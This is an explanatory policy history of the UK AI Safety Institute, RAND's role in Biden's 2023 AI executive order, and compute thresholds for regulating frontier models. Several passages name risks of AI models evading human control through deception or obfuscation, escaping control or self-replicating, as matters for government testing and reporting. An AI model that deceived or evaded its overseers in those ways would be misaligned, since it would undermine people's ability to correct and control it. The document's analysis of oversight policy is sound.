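Blair, a former Labour prime minister, runs the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank. He wrote both reports with Hague, a former Conservative leader, which gave their proposals an audience in both main parties. The February report called for the state to be reorganised around science and technology, with specialist advisers regularly meeting the prime minister. In June, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) applied the argument to AI.

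They described the taskforce as already in existence, praised the government for creating it and said its £100 million was too little. They recommended what it should become and what should exist alongside it.

| Proposal of 13 June 2023 | Already under way? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A national laboratory to test, understand and control AI | Partly: companies had agreed to early access for testing | The institute tests models but does not regulate |
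| A taskforce lead who reports to the prime minister | Probably: the appointment came five days later | Hogarth reported to Sunak and the technology secretary |
| Freedoms like those of the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce | Yes: that was the government's model | The government promised similar delegated authority |
| Abolition of the AI Council | Unclear | The council had gone by September 2023 |
| An end to the Alan Turing Institute's AI work | No sign of it | The government said the new institute would work closely with the Turing |

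Sentinel and the AI Safety Institute are both public laboratories that hire technical experts to examine the most capable models, but the Institute lacks most of the features that would identify Sentinel as its source. Blair and Hague wanted an international research effort, loosely like the physics laboratory CERN, that would grow within five years into the "brain" of a global AI regulator. Companies above a certain size might have to join by law. Blair and Hague cited DeepMind's old budget of about £1 billion a year to indicate the scale needed, and they thought an underfunded laboratory would be worse than none. The government created a national body with voluntary access, a much smaller budget and, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, no role as a regulator.

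Hogarth had his own proposal similar to Sentinel, called the "Island". *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, by the AI company Conjecture, cites it as a model for moving research on powerful AI out of private firms and into a secure multinational facility. The government did not build the Island either, even with Hogarth in charge of the Taskforce.

The abolition of the AI Council is more likely to reflect the Blair Institute's influence. The proposal was specific, and by 12 September Lawrence was telling peers about his time on the council "when it existed". He did not say who decided to close it or when, so ministers may have decided before the report. As for the reporting line, a government is unlikely to find a chair, negotiate the sale of his investments and settle whom he answers to in five days. Drafts of the report could have reached Downing Street earlier, but there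 is no public evidence that they did.

### Four accounts of the beginning

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives Sunak's account, which traces the institute to the Downing Street meeting with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that AI was advancing so fast that it surprised even them.

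TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a different account of the meeting, based on two people with knowledge of it. In this account, after some polite talk about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised the visitors by asking about the risks and why they had signed a statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also got each of them to agree to let British officials from an existing taskforce test new models before release. TIME places the meeting about three weeks before Sunak's speech of 12 June, but the statement was not published until 30 May. The executives may have signed it before publication, or the sources may have merged two conversations.

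In either version, the meeting is a much better explanation for the access agreement than for the taskforce. It could be the origin of the institute only in the sense that it gave an existing body a specific task.

A third account centres on Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired the government's research agency ARIA and was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies. According to a 2024 TIME profile, he helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023 and later led the negotiations at the Bletchley summit. This account fits the dates and the way such bodies usually come about, with a trusted outsider working on the plan alongside officials. But "helped design" could mean anything from proposing the idea to commenting on a draft.

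The influence of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank concerned with extreme risks, is the hardest to judge because it works largely through private briefings. Its *Our Work* lists AI policy proposals from September 2022, before ChatGPT, and continuing advice to the technology department. The centre claims no credit there for the taskforce. In August 2022, it responded to the government's review of computing power jointly with OpenAI and two other research centres. It therefore had access early enough that it could have influenced the taskforce.

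*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), its best-known paper from the period, was published jointly with a security centre at the Turing Institute. It appeared in August, too late to prompt the taskforce or the summit, since the taskforce already had a chair and the summit was scheduled. The paper recommended model reporting to regulators, a system for collecting incidents, assessments before release, and "red lines" to keep autonomous agents out of critical infrastructure. It also recommended that ministers explore licensing and legal liability for developers. Most of these proposals were for regulation, while Sunak's government was offering research.

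### From building to testing

The taskforce's purpose changed within months, and the more revealing question is who changed it. In April the government was paying for both opportunity and safety. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later described three core parts to the taskforce's mission: safety research, new uses of AI in public services, and stronger British capabilities. By November only safety research had moved to the institute, and the department kept the other two.

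In evidence to the House of Lords, published as the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), Lawrence said he had chaired a group that fed ideas to the taskforce on the department's behalf. The group looked at practical matters like government call centres and "did not have a defence idea". He wondered why the security work was not happening in the Ministry of Defence.

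Hogarth told the same hearing that Sunak had instructed him to build a research team quickly and work out the right guardrails. He denied that the taskforce had given up on opportunities, and said it was putting national security first. Seven weeks later the government made the split permanent, so the institute never got to opportunities.

The turn therefore came between late April and mid-June, before Hogarth's appointment. On 12 June Sunak said in a speech that leading on AI also meant leading on AI safety, and announced the access deal. Blair and Hague published the next day. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety research would be a key focus ahead of the summit.

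Sunak himself was most likely responsible for the change. Clifford and the company chiefs were the outsiders best placed to influence him, and public warnings from AI researchers that spring must have helped. There is no comparable evidence that a think tank influenced him. The Blair report may have prompted one request, which failed. TIME reported that in the weeks after the speech, officials asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Blair and Hague had just suggested that companies give Sentinel their code and other details, but anyone planning to inspect a model would think to ask for its weights anyway.

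The government could have responded to ChatGPT with something other than testing. Ben Brooks of Stability AI told the Lords committee that France had in the same period put €40 million into open-source development and €500 million into wider work on language models. The United States set up its own safety institute in the week of the Bletchley summit and President Biden's executive order on AI, but it did not sign access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic until August 2024. Without Sunak's decision, Britain would probably still have had a taskforce, but it might have looked more like the French programme.

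### The Bletchley summit

Sunak held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI's risks. Nine companies agreed to let government institutes test their models before release. The participants also commissioned the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio to lead a scientific report on advanced AI.

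On the second day, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent institute. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the new institute had already agreed partnerships with its American counterpart and with Singapore. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis supplied supportive quotes for the press release.

The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. It would test whether AI systems could help with crime and weapons or harm society, whether their safeguards were weak, and whether they had abilities that could let them escape human control. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the institute would not declare any model safe or take responsibility for a release. The department promised to continue the 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade, if the need remained.

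### Did outsiders capture the agenda?

Critics have argued that a small network shifted Britain's attention from present harms to speculative catastrophes. They point to real links with AI companies and with effective altruism, a movement whose donors have given large sums to reduce extreme risks from AI. Paul Christiano, on the taskforce's advisory board, had worked at OpenAI and has long had ties to the movement. Jade Leung, who became the institute's chief technology officer, also came from OpenAI and was lead author on the 2019 paper on AI export controls. By June 2022 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had received more than $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on extreme risks.

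Members of the Lords committee made a milder version of the complaint in September 2023. Baroness Harding pointed out that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and said that Hogarth seemed to be building a "single-discipline task force". Lawrence warned of regulatory capture by large technology companies, which have an interest in keeping their systems closed.

The appointees were a mixed group that leaned strongly towards security. Besides Christiano and Bengio, the board included Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising family doctor. Clifford was vice-chair. Officials who work on cyberattacks and biological weapons already had reason to be interested in AI that might help with either, without effective altruists persuading them. Harding was right that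 the board lacked ethicists, though, and including a doctor does little to answer her point about civil society.

Hogarth himself had a clear conflict of interest because he had invested in several AI companies. When the UK government appointed him, it said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or related safety tools. He told the Lords that he and Sarah Munby, the department's top civil servant, had gone through every investment he had made. The job was unpaid and meant selling valuable shares, so it was a poor way to enrich himself. One of his stakes was in Anthropic, whose value, according to The New York Times, rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in 2026.

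Hogarth made a sacrifice in selling his holdings, but the disclosure was less impressive, since neither the press release nor his evidence listed the holdings or the dates of sale. When the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, also asked about his business, which was still investing in start-ups, he answered about his personal investments. She suggested that the department publish the details, and he welcomed the idea. Clifford's position raised a different problem, because he was Sunak's joint representative for the summit, chair of ARIA and vice-chair of the board. In the taskforce's September progress report, the UK government presented this overlap as a sign of good coordination.

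Sunak had chosen safety by 12 June, so if anyone captured the agenda, they did it before most of these people arrived. The companies' influence is easier to see in what happened afterwards. When they refused to hand over their models' weights, officials dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake. TIME reported a compromise on the remaining terms, under which the companies would keep no logs of the government's tests and the testers would put no classified information into the models. Officials had concluded that they could not risk antagonising the companies, which could stop cooperating. The companies have more power over the institute through this dependence than through any former employee on its staff.

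### The institute in 2026

When Hogarth arrived, the only person in the department with a background in machine learning research was a special adviser who had left a PhD. By September 2023 he had hired ten researchers, and the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* put the technical team at more than 30 in May 2024. The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In May 2026 it had about 100 staff and £360 million in public funding, according to The New York Times, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million for the year.

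By then, its testers had found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement. But it keeps much of its research private, and companies do not tell it how they train their models.

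The institute has also outlasted Sunak's government and kept some of its early people. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her promotion and a role advising a new AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 one. By November Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street, was one of the institute's two directors.

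Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge the institute highly effective and count similar bodies in ten other countries. They also warn that its access to unreleased models is under threat. Blair and Hague had raised the possibility of legally requiring companies to open their models to inspection, and before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models. In November 2026 the institute still had no legal power to make a company share a model.

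## President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which among other things required companies to tell the government about their largest AI models. RAND, a large think tank that does much of its research under government contract, contributed to the drafting. Its president was Jason Matheny, who had founded CSET and then worked in Biden's White House. RAND and its critics disagree about how much it contributed. Donald Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

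### What companies had to report

An executive order tells federal agencies how to use powers they already have. Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. Section 4 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports.

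One duty fell on developers of "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping amateurs build biological weapons or by evading human control. Developers had to report:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training from attack
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
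- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response

The order also required anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power.

Until Commerce wrote its own definitions, the duties covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also covered clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would take about 12 days at full theoretical speed to perform 10^26 operations. It would have required about 320,000 A100s, the chips that the 2022 export controls targeted.

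Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance, the order required developers to give the government the results of any tests they chose to run, but did not require them to run any. It gave the government no power to block a model. *On the Executive Order*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, described the rule as leaving companies free to act as they liked, provided they told the government about it, but still called the reporting requirements "the biggest game in the whole document".

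A separate provision, on foreign customers of American cloud companies, rested on an emergency-powers law instead of the Defense Production Act.

All of this took up a few paragraphs of an order that, according to Pirate Wires, Brookings called the longest ever written. Akin Gump's *Timeline* (2023) lists instructions to more than 20 agencies, with deadlines of 30 to 365 days. The order also covered workers' rights, discrimination, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI. Williams's *Summary* (2023), written for a privacy group, highlights its support for technologies that protect personal data. Even section 4 went well beyond reporting, covering the screening of synthetic DNA orders and the labelling of AI-generated images. Nobody has produced evidence that RAND wrote most of these provisions.

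### RAND's part in the drafting

Politico reported RAND's involvement in December 2023. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out Politico's findings in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Politico, a senior information scientist and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. The scientist was presumably Jeff Alstott, who had worked alongside Matheny in the White House. A RAND spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

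Both descriptions could be accurate. A recommendation to the White House may well take the form of draft text, which officials may rewrite completely before the president signs the order. Politico's account is good evidence that RAND was involved in the drafting, but it does not show how much of RAND's wording remained in the final order.

Cruz also wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" days before the signing that RAND had helped. A statement made before any controversy is more credible than one made afterwards. Still, think tank directors like to be associated with important decisions, and a general remark about helping does not connect RAND to any particular paragraph of the order.

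RAND later played down its role further. In September 2025 a spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, though RAND's researchers had supplied "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* reported. This doesn't contradict Matheny's remark, which was about his organisation. But RAND was by then trying to work with the administration that had revoked the order, so it had a reason to minimise its part. If officials did ask for the help, they had already decided to write something on the subject, so RAND could have influenced the order's contents but not the decision to issue one.

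Cruz's letter of 13 September 2024 relies on Politico for its account of the drafting. Its main new claim is that the order "captures all six" recommendations Alstott made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. Cruz did not list the recommendations or the matching passages. The testimony came only six weeks before the signing, when the drafting was probably well advanced. Alstott may have been repeating in public what he had already sent to the White House, or he may have known what was in the draft. A match would be evidence that he and the drafters were in close contact, but it could not show who persuaded whom.

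Some of the letter is wrong. Cruz described section 4 as a plan to control speech, but its content provisions cover labelling and detecting AI-generated material, and none of them gives the government power over which opinions Americans may read. He also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy is a separate funder. It gave OpenAI a grant, and its main donor invested in Anthropic.

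Cruz's questions were better than his accusations. He gave RAND two weeks to explain its role in detail and name everyone who had worked on the order, and the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists a further question about meetings. Comparing RAND's drafts with the final text would settle most of the dispute, but neither Cruz's letter nor RAND's statements quote the drafts.

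RAND's experts had also wanted licensing of advanced AI, a much stronger measure than reporting. On 19 April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed licensing plan to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. Politico's October 2023 article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, revealed that he had asked the recipients to keep the plan off the public internet. RAND said this was because the plan was not yet final. Matheny also recommended licensing to Congress.

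The order contained no licensing scheme, so it stopped short of what RAND's experts wanted, whereas officials had gone further on chip controls than CSET's papers advised. The omission is weak evidence against RAND's influence, because Alstott had intended his plan for Congress, and a president would have struggled to create a licensing system without a new law.

### Company promises and White House staff

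In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had promised the White House that they would test their models before release, share information about risks and protect their model weights. The tests were to cover subjects that included biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, the use of tools and self-replication. The order's interim list has the same four subjects in the same sequence. This is nearly conclusive evidence that the White House took the list from its own agreement with the companies. RAND could still have influenced the list if it also helped shape the July promises.

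The promises were not legally binding and did not include numerical thresholds or reports on computing clusters. RAND's drafts would matter most for these parts of the reporting duties. But Ben Buchanan and others from CSET are another plausible source, even for these parts. They had brought their interest in computing power to the White House in 2021 and did not need RAND to explain it.

Government lawyers must have had a large say in the use of the Defense Production Act. An outsider can suggest which law to use, but the Justice Department normally reviews an executive order before the president signs it, and Commerce would have had to defend the reporting requirement in court.

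Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, called his colleague Elizabeth Kelly a "driving force" behind the order when he announced her appointment as head of the new US AI Safety Institute, according to The Washington Times (2024). People tend to be generous with praise on such occasions. But someone on the president's staff very likely did drive an order of this size, and Pirate Wires later traced 35 former Biden staffers who had worked on AI policy.

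The administration had also been moving towards an order for some time. In a May fact sheet, the White House (2023) described consultations with companies, researchers and civil rights groups. It also listed earlier work it was building on, including a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and NIST's framework for managing AI risks.

Biden would almost certainly have signed an order on AI without RAND, and it would probably have included some duty to share safety results. RAND may have made the reporting duties more precise, and perhaps helped extend them to computing clusters. That would be a real contribution, but much smaller than Cruz's phrase "outsized role in drafting the AI Executive Order" suggests.

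### RAND's grants from Open Philanthropy

Cruz wrote that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks. That figure combines the $5.5 million in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) and the $10.5 million in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). It excludes a biosecurity gift, which Politico put at $10 million and Open Philanthropy's page later listed as $14 million. RAND received more grants after the order.

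| Date | Amount | Use | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| May 2023 | $14 million | Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, research, RAND's graduate school and a China centre | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
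| 2024, probably July | $5 million | Emerging technology | Open Philanthropy |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Same four uses as in October 2023 | Good Ventures |

These gifts total $46 million. The October 2023 gift arrived in the month the order was signed, too late to have paid for the drafting. The April gift was early enough, but Alstott was already circulating a detailed licensing plan that month, so he had probably formed his views before the money came. He and Matheny also knew the White House from working there. The April and May gifts could still have paid for staff time.

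The funder let Matheny decide how to spend the money, and RAND said its rules prevent any donor from influencing its conclusions. This makes it less likely that the funder gave direct instructions, though a donor who trusts the recipient's judgement doesn't need to. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reported that the rise of effective altruists in RAND's leadership had led to accusations within the organisation.

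Matheny's tie to Anthropic looked worse than the grants. In September 2023, a month before the signing, he became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. RAND said it had reviewed the position for conflicts of interest and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". The reporting duties are also hard to see as a favour to Anthropic, because they applied to the largest developers and not to their smaller competitors.

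### The Horizon fellows

The charge against RAND was part of a wider one. Politico's October article, published shortly before the signing, focused on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for what became its first group of fellows.

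By October 2023, more than a dozen fellows were working in Washington. Three senators who were leading on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing system, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Others worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, and at RAND and CSET.

Critics quoted in Politico made two separate complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on human extinction would draw attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation, and that licensing would entrench the biggest companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thought no fellow should work on issues in which the organisation paying them had a policy interest, and called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

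Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing fellows. Politico found an August 2022 document that weakens Zwetsloot's reply. The document said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy’s interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

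Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, argued that licensing rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and help everyone else. Other experts disputed this, and Raji reasonably argued that a small firm might never get a licence. The network was also divided on licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said that it "looks like picking winners".

TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund congressional fellows. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) discussed reports that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid staff in Biden's science office. These precedents make Horizon less unusual, but Stretton's objection would apply to any donor with a policy agenda.

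The charge applies more to Congress than to the executive order. Politico found fellows helping senators with bills but did not identify any among the order's drafters. The best evidence that someone planned to gain influence through appointments is a 2017 speech to effective altruists, quoted by Fox News, in which Matheny said that even "fairly junior positions" in government could "wield incredible influence". RAND said he was interested in encouraging talented young people to enter public service. The speech shows that he wanted sympathetic people in government, but not that any of them changed this order.

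The accusation has continued since the order ended. In September 2026, *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) reported both claims of a coordinated campaign and Coefficient Giving's interest in a $1 billion AI effort. By then, the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for spreading "doom". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI. According to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz had tried to remove one ground for suspicion in 2025 by moving his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

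### Revocation and what survived it

Executive orders appeal to think tanks mainly because they are fast. Biden signed this one eleven months after ChatGPT's release, while Congress was still holding hearings on AI. The White House (2024) said agencies had completed every action due in the order's first year, more than a hundred in all.

In an April 2024 paper that Cruz quoted, RAND's own researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order and advised Congress to consider something more permanent. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the reporting requirements.

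Third Way (2026), a centrist think tank, complained that presidents had built up and torn down safeguards for frontier models several times "by the stroke of a pen". But the executive branch also imposed the October 2022 chip controls, and Trump kept most of them. Both parties supported their purpose, which was to hold back China. Republicans had campaigned against Biden's AI order, so whatever RAND achieved through it depended on who won the next election.

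The testing work survived better. The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, worked through voluntary agreements with companies, and these did not need the order. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to The Daily Signal. Yet the centre kept testing, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, Fortune (2026) reported.

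Congress worried early on about RAND's possible influence on this work. In December 2023 the House science committee wrote to NIST about its reliance on outside research, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023). By June 2026 the political concern was whether the centre would survive. After The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining it in, the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026) defended the centre's staff as a "trusted resource" for American AI companies.

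That month Trump signed his own order, which asked companies to give the government early access to advanced models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had lobbied him against signing such an order in May. In a statement from his office, *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026), Democratic Sen. Mark Warner called Trump's order partly "a rehash" of Biden's.

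The resemblance is loose. Biden had required reports but not access to the models, while Trump asked for access but made it voluntary. In *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response to Trump’s Latest AI Executive Order*, Representative Don Beyer complained that access was voluntary. Trump's request is closer to the deal that Rishi Sunak made with three companies in June 2023. Warner himself named other sources, including bipartisan bills and three years of intelligence legislation. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had alarmed officials that spring, explain the timing better than anything RAND wrote in 2023.

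Within two weeks the government went further than Biden had. Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take down its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the result as effectively a licensing regime. Alstott had proposed licensing three years earlier, but he had wanted Congress to pass a law. Trump's order gave Commerce only a consultative role in designing the tests, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. In August senators were still asking which legal powers the administration meant to use (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

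## Training-compute thresholds in AI rules

Biden's executive order applied its reporting duties to AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, calls this the first real example of a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union soon set a lower threshold of 10^25, while lawmakers in California and New York used Biden's figure of 10^26. The idea has a clear history in research by think tanks, universities and AI companies, but it is much harder to establish where the numbers came from.

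### Why regulators count compute

Regulators would prefer to measure how dangerous a model is, but that means testing it, which is slow, expensive and possible only once the model exists. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need, because it has to reserve the chips. As Heim and Koessler point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the model's design or data.

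Compute is also a rough guide to a model's ability, because of the "scaling laws" that had convinced Ben Buchanan of its importance before he joined the White House. A high threshold also spares small developers, because compute costs money. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, estimated how much in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). He assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second and that a good training run achieves 40 percent of this. Reaching 10^26 operations then takes about 35 million chip-hours, which cost $69 million at $2 an hour. Clark added 50 percent for bugs and failed runs, bringing the total to $104 million. A model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 would cost a tenth of that, about $10 million.

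Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually applies to smaller companies.

### Working out a model's training compute

For most language models, a simple rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

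Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under half the American one. Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to exceed 10^26 operations.

The EU also counts compute that a developer spends fine-tuning a model after pre-training, the main training run. This added little to the total for general-purpose models up to 2024. Heim and Koessler estimated fine-tuning at about 1 percent of pre-training compute, and at most 14 percent in the general-purpose models they knew of. Adding 14 percent would raise Llama's total only to 4.3 × 10^25 operations.

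The threshold is the total number of operations used in training, not a speed. The Associated Press article *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (O'Brien, 2024) mistakenly gave it as 10^26 operations per second. A computer that fast would be a million times as powerful as the clusters that Biden's order covered.

### "Frontier AI Regulation"

The researchers who studied chip exports had treated compute as something governments could control. Using it to decide which AI models to regulate went a step further, and AI companies were discussing something similar by early 2023. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of SB 1047, quotes an OpenAI statement from that period. OpenAI suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased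 the compute used for new models.

The most important paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), came out in July 2023, less than four months before Biden's order. It proposed safety standards for the most capable models, a duty to register and report them, and means of enforcement, possibly including licences. Its 24 authors came from think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, the Center for a New American Security, Brookings and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, as well as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Jade Leung, later of the UK's AI Safety Institute, was a lead author while at OpenAI. According to the acknowledgements, Heim, Clark and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy gave comments.

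The paper mentions 10^26 only in an appendix, as an example. It offers no "definite recommendation" on how to define the models a regulator should cover. One simple option it describes is to cover any general-purpose model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 operations. It warns that better algorithms would make such a threshold less useful over time, and suggests a formula that would lower the threshold as newer models did better on standard tests. Another option is to cover only models more capable than those already shown to be safe.

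### The thresholds compared

| Rule | Training compute | Added conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data are mainly biological sequences | None; the Commerce Department could change the figures | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25, including work after pre-training | Developers may argue that a model poses no systemic risk; the European Commission may add models below the line | In force |
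| California's SB 1047, final version (2024) | More than 10^26 | Training compute worth over $100 million; a separate line of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Extra duties for developers with annual revenue over $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26 | Compute costs over $100 million, or over $5 million for a model distilled from a covered one | Amended before taking effect |
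| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 10^26 | Main duties for developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Developers train a distilled model on a larger model's answers, which can give the smaller model much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost.

When California's legislature passed SB 1047, the $100 million condition added almost nothing to the compute threshold, since Clark had just estimated that 10^26 operations cost about that much. As chips became cheaper, a training run of that size would have cost less than $100 million and escaped the law. This would have kept small developers exempt as they became able to afford such runs, but it would also have released large developers from some of their duties, whether or not their models were dangerous.

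### Who chose the numbers?

Biden's order gives no reason for its 10^26 threshold. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found that none of the policies using 10^25 or 10^26 had justified choosing that number over a larger or smaller one. The best evidence on the American figure is in the order's definition of a dangerous model.

Anderljung and colleagues had listed four examples of dangerous abilities, including "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The White House listed three in its order, including "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The other two, weapons that non-experts could make and powerful cyberattacks, also match the paper closely. The White House left out the paper's remaining example, personalised disinformation.

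Two people writing independently would be very unlikely to arrive at that phrase about deception, so it is very strong evidence of a connection between the texts. However, both could have borrowed from an older document, and the wording could have reached the White House through someone else's draft, such as RAND's. Whoever wrote the definition had probably read *Frontier AI Regulation* or something based on it, and so had probably also seen 10^26 suggested as a threshold.

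The number itself is much weaker evidence, because officials could easily have arrived at it on their own. The companies' July 2023 promises to the White House already applied mainly to models more powerful than any then available. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts 10^26 at roughly five times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Anyone looking for a round number just above GPT-4's compute would have chosen 10^26. The threshold also suited the companies whose staff had helped write the paper, since it covered none of their existing models.

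The order's lower threshold for biology probably had a different source. *Frontier AI Regulation* excluded narrow models, including those designed to work on pathogens, and recommended separate rules for them. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense in biology. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a great many laboratories could train one above any useful threshold, and researchers knew little about how the tools' abilities grew with compute.

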